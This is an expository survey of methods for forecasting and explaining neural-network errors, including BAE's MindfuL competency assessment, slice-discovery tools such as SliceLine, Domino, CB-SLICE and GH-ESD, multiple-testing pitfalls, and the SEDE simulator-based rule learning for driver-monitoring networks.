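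### The conditions that MindfuL named

The classifier's own estimate that the way was blocked influenced the error forecasts more than any other input. A high estimate made the predictor less likely to forecast an error. The estimate may be a sensible input, but it isn't a condition in the surroundings. An operator who learns that a forecast is low because the classifier's estimate is closer to "free" still doesn't know whether rain, darkness or a nearby wall is the cause.

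The topics differed little in influence. Allen suspects that the predictor needed all of them, and hoped to develop topics that separate the features relevant to the task from the rest of the image. Topic 7, whose images include unusual lighting and close views of bare walls, was odd because its absence raised the forecast for some images and lowered it for others.

SHAP gave clearer results for the strategy forecasts. High shares of Topics 16, 19 and 0 counted towards the "shadow detection" strategy, and high shares of Topics 1 and 15 counted against it. This makes sense for Topics 1 and 15, which are the topics for dark images, where few shadows are visible. The concrete barriers of Topic 0 and the buildings of Topic 19 can both cast shadows, but Topic 16 has no recognisable theme that could explain its influence. The same five topics were the most important for all 11 strategies.

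Allen also compared SHAP with Gini importance, which measures how much each input helps a set of decision trees separate the outcomes over the whole data set. Both methods ranked the same two inputs as most important to the error forecasts, and she took this as support for SHAP. But both measure what a predictor relies on, so they would also both pick out a condition that is only a proxy for the real cause. Theorems limit what such attributions can reveal even about the predictor.

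She acknowledges that the attributions were hard to check without ground truth, and relies on their fit with human intuition. A simulator offers a better test. The team had driven the robot along roughly the same route by day and by night, so they could have compared the classifier's error rates in the two worlds and checked whether the credits for the dark topics matched the difference. They could also have placed the simulated robot at exactly the same spots and changed only the light. If the change had a large effect on the classifier but the dark topics received little credit, or the reverse, that would have shown the attribution to be misleading.

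### Statements for the user

MindfuL's interface shows the camera image with the forecast, the predicted strategy, the most influential topics and the number of similar past images. A topic counts as "high" or "low" when its share is more than two standard deviations above or below its average. Other software turns the results into sentences, and a final component recommends continuing or a manual override. In one of Allen's examples, a robot driving through rain nears a building on its left, and the forecast probability of success falls to 51%. She finds this intuitive, since rain and a close building are likely to make the task harder. However, a single plausible case is weak evidence, because a predictor that is right no more often than the base rate will also make some forecasts that look sensible.

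BAE Systems' *MindfuL™ technology to provide transparency and build user trust* (2020) gives two examples of statements the project was meant to produce. In one, the machine has navigated obstacles 1,000 times in sunny, dry surroundings, with more than 99% accuracy under similar conditions. In the other, it has done so only 100 times in rain, with 80% accuracy, and the user should take over. If the 80% comes from those 100 attempts, the true rate is probably between about 71% and 87%, so the difference from 99% is too large to be chance.

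These sentences are easy to act on, but they record past performance and do not show what caused it. The records would look the same whether rain caused the errors or the rainy scenes were also darker and darkness caused them, yet a reader will naturally take the second sentence to mean that rain is the cause. The sentences also depend on labels such as "rain", which the topics do not supply. Without a label, MindfuL could offer at most a rule like the one Allen describes, in which a high share of Topic 3 goes with Strategy 4 and a 95% chance of success. She argues that a user could still compare the occasions when such a rule applies and look for a common theme. Avionics International describes a second interface for this purpose, in which users review past data and add labels.

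The name of the condition does not matter much for some uses. Allen imagines an analyst and a machine searching 1,000 images for aircraft. MindfuL finds that 100 images are unlike anything in the training data and that 10 more have a low expected success rate. The analyst checks those 110 and leaves the rest to the machine. This needs only a good familiarity count and a good forecast. The names matter more when someone wants to prevent the errors, for instance by adding a light or collecting more training images.

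### The 2022 follow-up

By 2022 the assessed system was the distance-estimating network of Planer and Sierchio, which learned from half of their 80,000 simulated images. Any obstacle within 8 metres required a manoeuvre. The topics now reflected the network's strategies and performance as well as the images. Planer and Sierchio report the following scores:

| Measure | What it covers | Score |
|---|---|---|
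| Coverage | Identifying the conditions that affect performance | above 95% |
| Correctness | Predicting the single strategy the network will use | 90% |
| Correctness | Predicting the likely mix of strategies under given conditions | 100% |
| Fidelity | Predicting performance from a few combinations of conditions | 80% |
| Fidelity | Predicting performance from the full set of topics | 99% |

MindfuL measures the network's competency on its training data and does not establish that the scores hold for unseen images. This matters a great deal because the earlier predictor fell from 98.8% to 68%. The new way of learning topics adds another risk, because an image's topic mix may partly reflect how the network responded to it, which would make that response easy to predict from the topics. A fair test therefore has to infer the topics from the sensor data alone, as the system would in use.

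Measuring coverage requires a complete list of the conditions that matter. In a simulator, the natural list is the settings the team chose. A score above 95% on that list would show that the topics reflect the known settings, but it would not include any influence that nobody had thought of.

Strategy correctness rose from 64% to 90%, but the assessed system, the images and the topics all changed, so we can't tell how much the new topics contributed. The 100% is for an easier task, because a prediction that a network will use strategy 1 for 70% of dark images and strategy 2 for the rest can be right without identifying the strategy used for any particular image.

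Fidelity is harder to interpret. Planer and Sierchio define it as how often an estimate falls within the expected band of performance, and say they used the Brier score. Lower Brier scores are better, so a fidelity of 99% may be one minus the Brier score. If so, for a system that succeeds 72% of the time, a predictor could reach 80% by always giving that overall success rate, without using any information about conditions. Reaching 99% this way would require a system that succeeds about 99% of the time. Without the system's overall success rate, neither figure shows how much the topics helped.

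The 80% fidelity score comes from a summary that uses only a few combinations of conditions, which a person could read. The 99% score comes from the full set of topics, which is much harder to follow. Some of the gap may be real information that the summary leaves out, and some may be overfitting, since a more detailed model nearly always fits its training data better. Testing both on new scenes would show how much of the gap is overfitting.

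Planer and Sierchio also define reliability, which is how often the network meets a requirement the operator sets. For example, an operator might require the network to detect 99% of obstacles in time to avoid them in sunny weather. MindfuL would identify the sunny weather from the topics, estimate whether the network will meet the requirement, and suggest another action if failure is likely. Of the four measures, reliability is the closest to what an operator needs, but they give no score for it.

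### After the programme

BAE Systems had a three-year contract worth about $5 million and planned to demonstrate MindfuL in simulation and on prototype hardware by the end of 2020. The scores in Allen's dissertation and the 2022 follow-up come from simulation. The assessed network in both was based on AlexNet, a 2012 design, so the error rates shouldn't be used to judge current systems.

Planer and Sierchio wrote that their research was continuing, with a focus on reliability and on controlling swarms of drones. DARPA's programme has since ended, but a US Defense Department website still listed it as current in March 2023. Babko-Malaya and colleagues published their proposal for automatic labels in June 2023. By September 2024, Planer was leading BAE's work on another DARPA programme, which develops autonomous air combat and tests it on F-16s (Soldier Systems, 2024).

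## Slice discovery: finding groups of inputs on which a model errs

The first version of MindfuL learned its topics from images alone, and Allen only afterwards looked at how they related to errors. Slice discovery starts from the errors instead. A slice is a subset of inputs that share a property and on which the assessed system does worse than on the rest. Researchers have written software that searches for slices. A slice can serve as a simple performance predictor that also gives a reason for its prediction. For example, if a car's software misses 30% of pedestrians at night, we can predict a 30% chance that it will miss any given pedestrian tonight, and the reason is that it is night.

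### Searching recorded attributes

The early tools worked on data in tables. In *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018) tried their tool, Slice Finder, on a model that predicts from US census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They measured the model's log loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives the correct answer a lower probability. A model that always answered 50% would have a loss of 0.69. The average loss over 30,000 people was 0.35, but it was 0.22 for women, 0.41 for men and 0.56 for the roughly 400 people with doctorates.

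Slice Finder defines a slice by one or more attribute values, such as "male" or "male and doctorate", and compares its members with everyone else. It keeps the slice if the difference in loss is both large and unlikely to be chance. The measure of size is

φ = √2 × (*L*₁ − *L*₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²),

where *L*₁ and *L*₂ are the average losses inside and outside the slice, and σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances. A value of 1 means that the averages are one standard deviation apart. Welch's t-test, a standard comparison of two averages, then checks for chance. Slice Finder starts with single values, adds a second value only to slices that failed one of the checks, and stops once it has as many slices as the user asked for.

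Its top five slices in the census data were married people, husbands, wives, and two groups that each shared an exact amount of capital gain. The 12,463 husbands and 1,406 wives made up nearly all of the 14,065 married people, so the first three slices are practically a single finding.

Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, object that the stopping rule can hide the worst slices. If "night" passes the checks, Slice Finder never looks at "night and rain". Their own tool gives every slice a score and finds the slices with the highest scores:

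score = α(*e*ₛ/*e* − 1) − (1 − α)(*n*/*n*ₛ − 1).

Here *e*ₛ is the error rate in the slice and *e* the overall error rate, while *n*ₛ and *n* are the numbers of inputs. The first term rewards a high error rate, the second penalises a small slice, and α sets the balance. Suppose a detector makes 1,000 errors on 10,000 road images:

| Slice | Images | Error rate | Score, α = 0.95 | Score, α = 0.9 |
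|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 2,000 | 30% | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Night and rain | 200 | 60% | 2.3 | −0.4 |

A small change in α reverses the order, so the "worst" slice depends partly on the user's taste for large slices. The search itself has four steps:

1. SliceLine scores every single attribute value and discards those with too few inputs, by default fewer than 32 or 1% of the data, whichever is more.
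2. It joins the remaining values in pairs and calculates the highest score that each pair could reach, given that a pair can't contain more inputs or more errors than either of its parts.
3. It discards pairs that could not score above zero or beat the best slices so far, and measures the others.
4. It repeats this with three values, then four, and so on.

If only 20 of the 1,000 errors happened in fog, for example, no combination that includes fog can score above zero with α at 0.95, so SliceLine can skip every such combination. This makes an exact search practical. On 192 million advertising records with about 76 million attribute values, only 209 values were common enough to consider, and searching combinations of up to six values took less than 45 minutes.

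The same search works on images that come with metadata. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) gives the example of a slice of men who are at least 90% hidden from view. But most images have no such metadata. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, use a language model to add it. The user describes any property in words, and the language model marks which inputs have it. *HiBug2* (2025) describes a tool that searches combinations of tags. Neither method can search for a property that no person or model has proposed.

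### Searching an embedding

An embedding is a list of numbers that a network computes for an input, and similar inputs usually get similar lists. d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, take the embedding from the last hidden layer of the assessed network and look for a region where the average loss is high. Each input *i* has the weight

*k*ᵢ = max(1 − τ‖*x*ᵢ − μ‖², 0),

where *x*ᵢ is its embedding, μ is the centre of the region and τ controls how narrow the region is. The method chooses μ and τ to maximise the weighted average loss,

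Σ *k*ᵢℓᵢ / Σ *k*ᵢ, provided that Σ *k*ᵢ ≥ *S*,

where ℓᵢ is the loss on input *i* and *S* is a minimum size. With τ = 0.25, inputs at distances of 0, 1 and 2 from the centre have weights of 1, 0.75 and 0. If their losses are 0.8, 0.4 and 5, the weighted average is 1.1/1.75, or about 0.63, and the third input has no influence however badly the network did on it. Without the minimum size, the region would shrink to the single worst input. The search begins with a region that covers all the data and moves and narrows it over 5,000 small adjustments. To find another region, the method reduces the losses of the inputs it has already covered and starts again.

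For a network that predicts gender from photographs of faces, the first five regions contained faces in profile, young children, shadowed or obscured faces, Black faces in poor light, and Asian faces, though the search had no labels for any of these. For a classifier of Amazon reviews, the search found reviews in Spanish, which the model consistently rated as negative because its training sentences were all in English. The individual reviews with the highest losses were of little use, because almost all of them had the wrong star rating. Results for chest X-rays and a question-answering test were less clear.

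A person still had to look at each region and name what its members shared. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) automated this step with a model that embeds images and text in the same space. It groups images that have similar embeddings, correct labels and predictions from the assessed system, then picks a description whose embedding is close to the group. Finding such groups matters in medicine. For example, some networks that detect collapsed lungs have learned to rely on chest drains, which doctors insert as treatment, so they often miss patients who have not yet been treated.

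To test Domino, the team built 1,235 test cases, each with a data set, a model and a slice on which the model was known to do badly. Some slices were rare in training, some broke a correlation that the model relied on, and some had many wrong labels. Domino found 36% of the slices, compared with at most 23% for earlier methods, and named the slice exactly in 35% of the cases. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) reports better precision than Domino on 886 public test cases of the same kinds. Its method favours slices whose members lie close together.

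### CB-SLICE: slices from the model's own concepts

Domino's descriptions come from a separate model, so they may refer to features that the assessed system does not use. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using concept bottleneck models. The first part of these models estimates the probability of each concept on a fixed list, such as "medium size" or "lake", and the second part predicts the class from those estimates alone. Every error therefore comes either from a wrong concept or from the wrong use of correct ones.

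CB-SLICE takes the images that the network misclassified and first looks for the concepts that most affect its predictions. Concept *i* gets the score

*T*ᵢ = (1 − *c*ᵢ) *D*(*y*₀‖*y*) + *c*ᵢ *D*(*y*₁‖*y*).

Here *c*ᵢ is the estimated probability that the concept is present, *y* is the network's prediction, *y*₀ and *y*₁ are its predictions with the concept set to absent and to present, and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which MindfuL uses to compare images. Suppose the network gives "medium size" a probability of 80% and "waterbird" 90%. Setting the concept to absent lowers "waterbird" to 40%, and setting it to present raises it to 95%. The score is then 0.2 × 0.751 + 0.8 × 0.017, or about 0.16. When the network is almost certain about a concept, the score is close to zero, so on any one image this step can overlook a concept that the network is confident about but gets wrong. CB-SLICE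 averages the scores over all the errors in each class and keeps the concepts with the highest averages.

CB-SLICE then clusters the misclassified images by their estimates for those concepts. It looks for the bell-shaped clusters that best fit the estimates, while also favouring clusters whose members share the same true concepts and the same predicted ones. Finally, it names each cluster by the concepts that would most change an image's membership if their values changed.

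Because the data include the true concepts, a user can see which named concepts the network got wrong. In one experiment, the network had to predict the sum of two handwritten digits. In one slice, it misread a 3 on the right as a 2 and answered 5 instead of 6. In another, it recognised both digits of a pair of ones but still predicted the wrong sum. The team had coloured 90% of such pairs red, and the slice contained the uncoloured ones, which were rare in training. The first problem calls for more varied images of the digit 3, and the second for more uncoloured pairs of ones.

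In the Waterbirds data set of bird photographs, most landbirds appear on land and most waterbirds on water, so a network may learn to rely on the background. CB-SLICE found a slice of landbirds that the network classified as waterbirds after misjudging whether they were medium-sized. About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data are waterbirds. The network correctly classified roughly 80% of landbirds on water, so the background alone does not explain these errors.

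Konforti and colleagues compared methods on data sets with known slices. For each known slice, they took the best-matching discovered slice and counted how many of its ten most typical members belonged to the known one. These are the average shares for networks whose two parts they trained one after the other:

| Data set | Known slices | GEORGE | Spotlight | Domino | HiBug2 | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
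| Waterbirds | Birds on the unusual background | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| CelebA | Blond men, women with heavy make-up | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| MetaShift | Cats outdoors, dogs indoors | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Digit sums | Uncoloured pairs of ones, pairs of twos | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.95 |

GEORGE is an earlier method that clusters the embeddings within each class. CB-SLICE does best on three data sets and ties with GEORGE on MetaShift. However, CB-SLICE's concept lists included background, hair colour, make-up and the colour red, which define many of the known slices. Spotlight and GEORGE had no such list. CB-SLICE also clusters only misclassified images, which the team considers a likely reason for its lead. If most errors fall in the known slices anyway, ten misclassified images chosen at random would also score well. Comparing CB-SLICE with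 this random baseline would show how much the clustering adds.

A user also needs a concept bottleneck model and a list of concepts that covers the cause of failure. A user with an ordinary network would have to add a concept layer to it or train a new model, and the slices would then explain the resulting model's errors.

### GH-ESD: hypotheses about objects

Object detectors outline the objects they find in an image, and whether they miss one can depend on its neighbours. The tags "bicycle", "person" and "partly hidden" do not show whether the person is hiding the bicycle or the bicycle is hiding the person. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, therefore starts from hypotheses written as full descriptions, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". A language model proposes some of them from a description of the task and derives others from captions that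 a vision-language model writes for objects in sample images.

The vision-language model then answers, for each object, whether the hypothesis applies. GH-ESD turns the answer into a number between 0 and 1,

*c* = exp(*z*_yes) / (exp(*z*_yes) + exp(*z*_no)),

where *z*_yes and *z*_no are the model's raw scores for answering yes and no. Raw scores of 2 and 0 give 0.88. If the hypothesis describes a real weakness, errors should become more common as *c* rises. GH-ESD sorts the objects with *c* above 0.5, moves a window along them and fits a straight line to the errors in each window. It keeps the hypothesis if the steepest line has a slope above 0.2. "Dumpsters that visually resemble trucks" passed this test. "Very distant cars" did not, since errors showed no consistent trend, and there were too few cars behind trees to judge.

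Taking the steepest of many lines is a weak safeguard when a window may contain as few as five objects. If five objects have scores of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 and the detector misses only the last, the slope is 2, ten times the threshold. The team also tried a rank correlation with a significance test, which separated real slices from false ones about as well.

Three researchers built a benchmark by studying the errors of four detectors and a segmentation model on more than 12,000 images and defining 42 slices, half of them for detection. Annotators spent 1,500 hours matching objects to the slices. On the detection slices, an average of 73% of the ten objects GH-ESD ranked highest belonged to the right slice, compared with 63% for HiBug2, 31% for its predecessor HiBug and 28% for an adapted version of FACTS, which was designed for whole images. The researchers replaced every error outside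 the defined slices with a correct answer, so the benchmark lacks the stray errors that would complicate a search in practice.

GH-ESD also returned far fewer slices than HiBug2 (102 against 3,666), and a larger share of them matched a known slice (74% against 36%). Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the matches. It had also generated GH-ESD's hypotheses, so its judgements may have been biased towards its own wording.

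The retraining experiment is stronger evidence because it used the slice to change how the model was trained. Fine-tuning a detector on all training images with bicycles raised its average precision for bicycles from 27.2 to 28.6. Giving more weight to images that matched "bicycle partially occluded by a person" raised it to 33.6. A control that gave the same extra weight to randomly chosen bicycle images would show how much of the gain came from selecting images that matched the description.

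Scores from different studies are hard to compare. Domino scores 1.00 on Waterbirds in the GH-ESD comparison but 0.72 in the table above, where Konforti and colleagues used different networks and changed the validation images. *HiBug2* notes that the field has no standard evaluation and that error slices in real data have no ground truth.

### Slices in language models

One mistake by a language model often belongs to a pattern. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5 whether London or Montreal is further north, and it wrongly answered Montreal. It may tend to place cold cities too far north. In their approach, a program picks a similar case, such as whether a move from Ulaanbaatar to Paris goes north or south, which GPT-5 also got wrong. The program then asks a person whether this is the same kind of mistake. It learns from each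 answer and chooses the next case, so that it can identify the slice with few questions.

The team tested this on online comments from the Jigsaw toxicity data set, using known groups such as comments about women or Christians and comments that readers had marked "disagree". The program predicted group membership from the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B. Requesting labels for the comments it was least certain about worked better than requesting them for random comments. A few hundred labels were enough for the groups about women and Christians, which have typical words. The "disagree" group was harder. The best result there was 85.8% accuracy with 250 of 12,504 labels, which is hard to judge without the base rate. Because the groups were fixed in advance, the experiment measured how many labels a program needs to learn a group. It did not test whether a toxicity classifier does worse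 on that group.

When a language model writes free text, there is often no single correct answer to compare it with. Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BEHAVIORBOX*, instead compare two language models by the probability that each gives to the next word in existing text. They represent every word in an 80-million-word collection by 768 numbers for its meaning in context and two for the models' probabilities. They scale up the two probabilities, which would otherwise have almost no influence. A sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild its input from a few active features, then describes each word with about 50 of 3,000 features.

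The words that activate a feature most strongly form a group. BehaviorBox keeps the group if the median difference between the two models' probabilities is above 0.1, or if one is typically more than 2.7 times the other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet names the group and checks the name, and the researchers correct or discard bad names.

Overall scores can hide groups of inputs on which either of two models does better. The 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and OLMo 2 have almost the same perplexity, a measure of prediction error per word, on the collection (9.86 and 9.80). Yet comparisons between these two families produced the most groups. Llama was better at quotation marks and tabs, for example, and OLMo at commas and semicolons. The chat version of Llama 2 has a perplexity of 13.9, much worse than the base version's, but it did better in 17 of the 26 groups that separated the two.

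### Two hundred harmless conditions

All these searches examine many candidates, and some will look bad by chance. If 200 conditions have no effect and a researcher tests each at the 5% level, about 10 will appear significant. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. A search makes this worse by reporting the most extreme results first.

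*AutoSlicer* (Liu, Rosen and Suganthan, 2022) tested 30,000 candidate slices of one data set at the 1% level and found 317 on which the model did significantly worse. If there had been no real difference on any of the 30,000, about 300 would still have come out significantly better or worse by chance. The two counts are not strictly comparable, because the paper left out slices that lay inside other significant ones. But a user given such a list can't tell which of the differences are real.

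A minimum slice size prevents the most extreme error rates that arise by chance. Suppose the true error rate is 10% everywhere. A slice of 10 images has a 7% chance of showing an error rate of at least 30%, so about 14 of 200 such slices would do so. For slices of 100 images, the chance is below one in a million, but about 15 of 200 would still show an error rate of 15% or more. Sagadeeva and Boehm argue that SliceLine needs no further correction because it has a minimum size and people inspect its short list. That is reasonable for millions of records, where 1% is a large slice, but much less so when the minimum is 32.

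Corrections for multiple tests make each test stricter. Tjuatja and Neubig checked eight of their findings by counting particular strings in new text written by the two larger models, with 13 billion parameters. Without any correction, six of the eight passed at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, giving 0.05/8 = 0.00625. Only three findings (tabs, "https" and commas) pass at that level. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the *p*-values, finds the largest *i* for which the *i*-th smallest is at most *i* × 0.05/8, and accepts all the findings up to that one. The sixth smallest is 0.03, below the limit of 0.0375, so all six pass. Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false find, whereas Benjamini–Hochberg limits the expected share of false finds among those accepted. Benjamini–Hochberg is usually the better choice when someone will check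 the search's results afterward.

Both need the number of tests in advance, but that number is unknown because Slice Finder stops once it has found enough slices. It therefore uses alpha-investing, which starts with a budget of allowed error, uses some for each test and adds some back after each significant result. Chung and colleagues use the whole available budget on each test, since the large slices come first and are the most likely to be real. If an early test finds nothing significant, little of the budget is left for later slices.

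The simplest remedy is to search one half of the data and test the finds on the other half. Of the 10 false finds among 200 harmless conditions, on average only about 0.5 would pass a second test at the 5% level. Many methods search validation images that the assessed system never trained on, but this alone does not help, because they use the same images to find a slice and to measure its error rate.

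| Method | Minimum size | Correction | Fresh data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slice Finder | – | Alpha-investing | – |
| SliceLine | 32 inputs or 1% of the data | – | – |
| AutoSlicer | Set by the user; 1 in the experiments | – | – |
| Spotlight | 2% or 5% of the data | – | – |
| Domino | – | – | Separate test images in its evaluation |
| CB-SLICE | Lower ranking for small slices | – | – |
| GH-ESD | 5 objects per window | Benjamini–Hochberg in one variant | Retraining on other images, for one hypothesis |
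| BehaviorBox | 10 words | – | New text, for eight findings |

### Missing properties and misleading names

Missing a slice may be more dangerous than reporting a false one, which wastes time. No statistical correction can recover a property that the data leave out. If crash reports don't record clothing, a search of their attributes will never return "reflective strips". An embedding can also lose properties. A network that learns to recognise dogs may give nearly the same embedding to a dog by day and by night, since the time of day doesn't change the answer. Errors caused by darkness would then be scattered across the embedding. An empty result therefore doesn't rule out slices defined by properties that the search couldn't represent.

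Some clusters have no single property to name. When d'Eon and colleagues ran GEORGE on the photographs of faces, the images in a cluster shared a gender label but varied in camera angle, lighting and obstructions. A description model will still describe such a cluster. *AttributionScanner* (2024) warns that descriptions like Domino's can become less meaningful when the images differ greatly from those the vision-language model was trained on. In one CB-SLICE experiment, Domino's description of a group of women misclassified as men included the word "man".

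A description can fit every member of a slice and still have nothing to do with the errors. Suppose a detector fails on 20 of the 40 images in a cluster, and all 40 show a dog on grass. If another 1,000 images of dogs on grass have the usual error rate of 10%, something else about those 40 images is causing the errors. The annotation method of Yang and colleagues makes it easy to check a description on new text, because a language model can pick out the matching inputs from a large collection.

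Slices with accurate descriptions can still overlap. The tool in *HiBug2* might return both "white object" and "sitting", for example, and many inputs fit both descriptions. *HiBug2* reports that fixing a model's errors on one slice also improved performance on slices that shared a tag with it, so ten slices may come from two or three underlying faults. An input in several slices also has several error rates, with no rule for combining them into one forecast.

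## SEDE: rules that describe when a driver-monitoring network fails

Most slice-discovery methods rely on a person or a language model to work out what the inputs in a slice have in common. With simulated images, this description can be numerical, because the simulator renders each image from known settings, such as the angle of a head or the position of a lamp. In *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems*, Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022) use this to explain failures on real photographs. Their method, SEDE, recreates the failures in a simulator and learns rules that describe them in terms of its settings. The team illustrates the idea with a hypothetical rule that a network misjudges a driver's gaze when the head turns by more than 60 degrees and the illumination angle exceeds 45 degrees, which leaves both eyes barely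 visible and in shadow.

### Hazards without a fault

A car can be dangerous even when every part works as designed. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers such hazards. According to *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), the standard describes a triggering condition as a specific condition of a scenario that initiates a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour, and it requires evaluating how the system responds. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) gives the example of a car that can't predict the behaviour of pedestrians it can't see. The car always has this weakness, but it matters only under the triggering condition, which is that a pedestrian is standing in a hidden area, perhaps behind a parked car.

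A good average score does not meet this requirement. In *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020) point out that under the standard's 2019 predecessor, engineers could set an accuracy target but remained liable for hazardous scenarios missing from the test set. Their example is a simulator that samples head angles uniformly from a range. Very few of its images show a head turned fully to one side, so a network that fails on those images can still score well.

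Engineers also have to estimate how often each condition occurs. Suppose a network fails 90% of the time in an extreme pose, which occurs in 0.1% of driving time, and 10% of the time in low light, which occurs in 20%. The pose then causes failures in 0.09% of driving time and low light in 2%, over 20 times as much. A rule in measurable terms is much more useful for this estimate than a group of images, because an engineer can measure how often drivers turn their heads past a given angle, but not how often they match such a group.

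### Clustering the failures

SEDE begins with HUDD, the method of the 2020 paper, which the group at the University of Luxembourg developed with the car-sensor supplier IEE. HUDD groups failing images by which parts of the network were responsible for the wrong answer. It starts from the score of that answer and passes it backwards through the network, dividing it at each step among the units that contributed:

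*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*z*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *z*ₖⱼ) *R*ⱼ

*R*ⱼ is the relevance of unit *j* in the later layer, and *z*ᵢⱼ is how much unit *i* in the earlier layer contributed to unit *j*. If unit *j* has a relevance of 0.9 and two earlier units contributed 2 and 1, they receive relevances of 0.6 and 0.3. The relevances for a whole layer form a heatmap.

HUDD measures the distance between two images as the Euclidean distance between their heatmaps. It starts with each image in its own cluster and merges clusters step by step. It repeats this for each layer and keeps the layer with the tightest clusters. For a network that classifies the direction of a driver's gaze, HUDD sorted 5,371 failing images into 16 clusters, so an engineer who looks at five images from each cluster sees only 80. One cluster contained eyes looking straight ahead. The network had no output class for that direction, so the remedy was to add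 one.

Fahmy and colleagues checked the clusters for three networks against simulator settings that they expected to cause errors, such as a gaze close to the boundary between two classes. A cluster passed if one of these settings varied much less than usual within it and had an average close to a value expected to cause errors. The pass rates were 87% for gaze, 57% for open or closed eyes and 88% for head pose. However, the test is lenient for the gaze angle, because the class boundaries are 45 degrees apart and an average within 11.25 degrees of one counted as close. Half of all possible angles are that close to a boundary.

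*Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2023) describes a later experiment in which the researchers introduced the causes of failure themselves. They took images that six networks had handled correctly and altered them until the networks failed, for instance by darkening them or drawing a mask over the face. They then compared 99 ways of clustering the failures. In the group of methods that included HUDD's heatmaps, the median purity, meaning the average share of a cluster's images with the same introduced cause, was 65%. The researchers attribute this mixing of causes to the fact that a heatmap shows where in the image the evidence lay, so it can't capture a cause that affects every pixel, such as darkness, blur or noise. Two blurred faces may end up in different clusters because one has a shadow on the mouth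 and the other on the eyes.

This is a serious weakness for safety analysis, because darkness is one of the first conditions an engineer would want to find. Clustering the images by features from VGG-16, a classifier trained on everyday photographs, worked much better. With the right clustering algorithm, the clusters had a purity of 94% and recovered 97% of the introduced causes, but only 85% of those that were rare among the failures. Attaoui and colleagues left it to future work to combine the best method with SEDE.

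### Recreating a cluster in the simulator

The failing photographs have no simulator settings, so SEDE searches for settings that produce images belonging to each cluster. It uses genetic algorithms, which keep a population of candidates, combine and randomly alter them, and retain the better ones. Each candidate is a list of settings from which SEDE renders an image. SEDE then runs the network on the image and computes a heatmap to check whether the image belongs to the cluster.

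The first search, called PaiR, looks for 25 varied images of the cluster. It gives each candidate a score, and lower is better:

score = *d* if *d* > 1, and *s* if *d* ≤ 1.

Here *d* is the heatmap distance from the cluster's most central image, divided by the cluster's radius, and *s* is the similarity of the candidate's settings to those of the nearest other candidate. Since *s* is never above 1, any image inside the cluster beats any image outside it. Once all 25 are inside, the search can improve only by making them less alike. (The paper's formula for *s* appears to have the wrong sign, since it would reward near-copies, but the reported diversity rose during the search.)

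A second search looks for a failing image near each of the 25, again with lower scores being better:

| Simulated image | Score |
|---|---|
| In the cluster, nearest to its target, and the network fails | 0 to 1, lower if closer to the target |
| In the cluster, nearest to its target, but the network is right | 1 to 2, lower if the network is less certain |
| In the cluster, but nearer to another target | 2 to 3 |
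| Outside the cluster | Above 3 |

The third search starts from these failing images and looks for the most similar image on which the network is right. That image need not belong to the cluster. The searches are slow because the two simulators in the study take 20 and 100 seconds to render an image. Together, the three searches averaged 80 hours with the faster simulator and 400 hours with the slower one.

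### Why the rules need images that pass

A search can converge on failing images that share an irrelevant feature. Fahmy and colleagues give the example of faces that all have blue eyes and a head turned by 45 degrees, when eye colour has no effect on the network. If the passing images were brown-eyed faces looking ahead, eye colour would separate the two groups just as well as head angle, and an algorithm might put either in the rule. The passing image most similar to a failing one probably also has blue eyes but a slightly smaller head angle. Only the angle then distinguishes the two images, and the difference shows roughly where the failures begin.

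SEDE learns the rules with PART, an algorithm that builds part of a decision tree, turns the branch covering the most images into a rule, removes those images and starts again. The order of the rules matters because each applies only if none of the earlier ones did. One example in the paper, for a network that estimates the pose of the head, has five:

1. The head is turned sideways by more than 50.34 degrees: failure.
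2. It is turned by less than 13.34 degrees: correct.
3. It is tilted by more than 60 degrees and turned by more than 30: failure.
4. It is tilted by 60 degrees or less: correct.
5. Anything else: failure.

SEDE converts this list into three alternative conditions with many negations. Together they mean that the network fails if the head turns by more than 50.34 degrees, or if it turns by at least 13.34 degrees and tilts by more than 60 degrees. Engineers would find the output easier to use if the software simplified it.

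PART leaves out any setting whose range is the same for failing and passing images, even though that setting can still matter. For example, if everyone in a cluster is looking up, the nearby passing images will show people looking up too. SEDE therefore adds the lowest and highest value of each missing setting among the failing images. This would also bring back the blue eyes if all the failing images had them, so eye colour stays out of a rule only if PaiR has varied it.

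Even well-varied images make the rules too narrow. If 25 images have values spread randomly over the full range of an irrelevant setting, those values will span 92% of it on average. One such setting narrows the rule only slightly, but with 20 the rule would cover only 0.92²⁰, or about 20%, of the combinations in which the same failure occurs. An engineer who used the full rule to estimate how often the condition arises would get about a fifth of the true figure, so the added ranges need checking before the rule is used for such estimates.

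### Three networks

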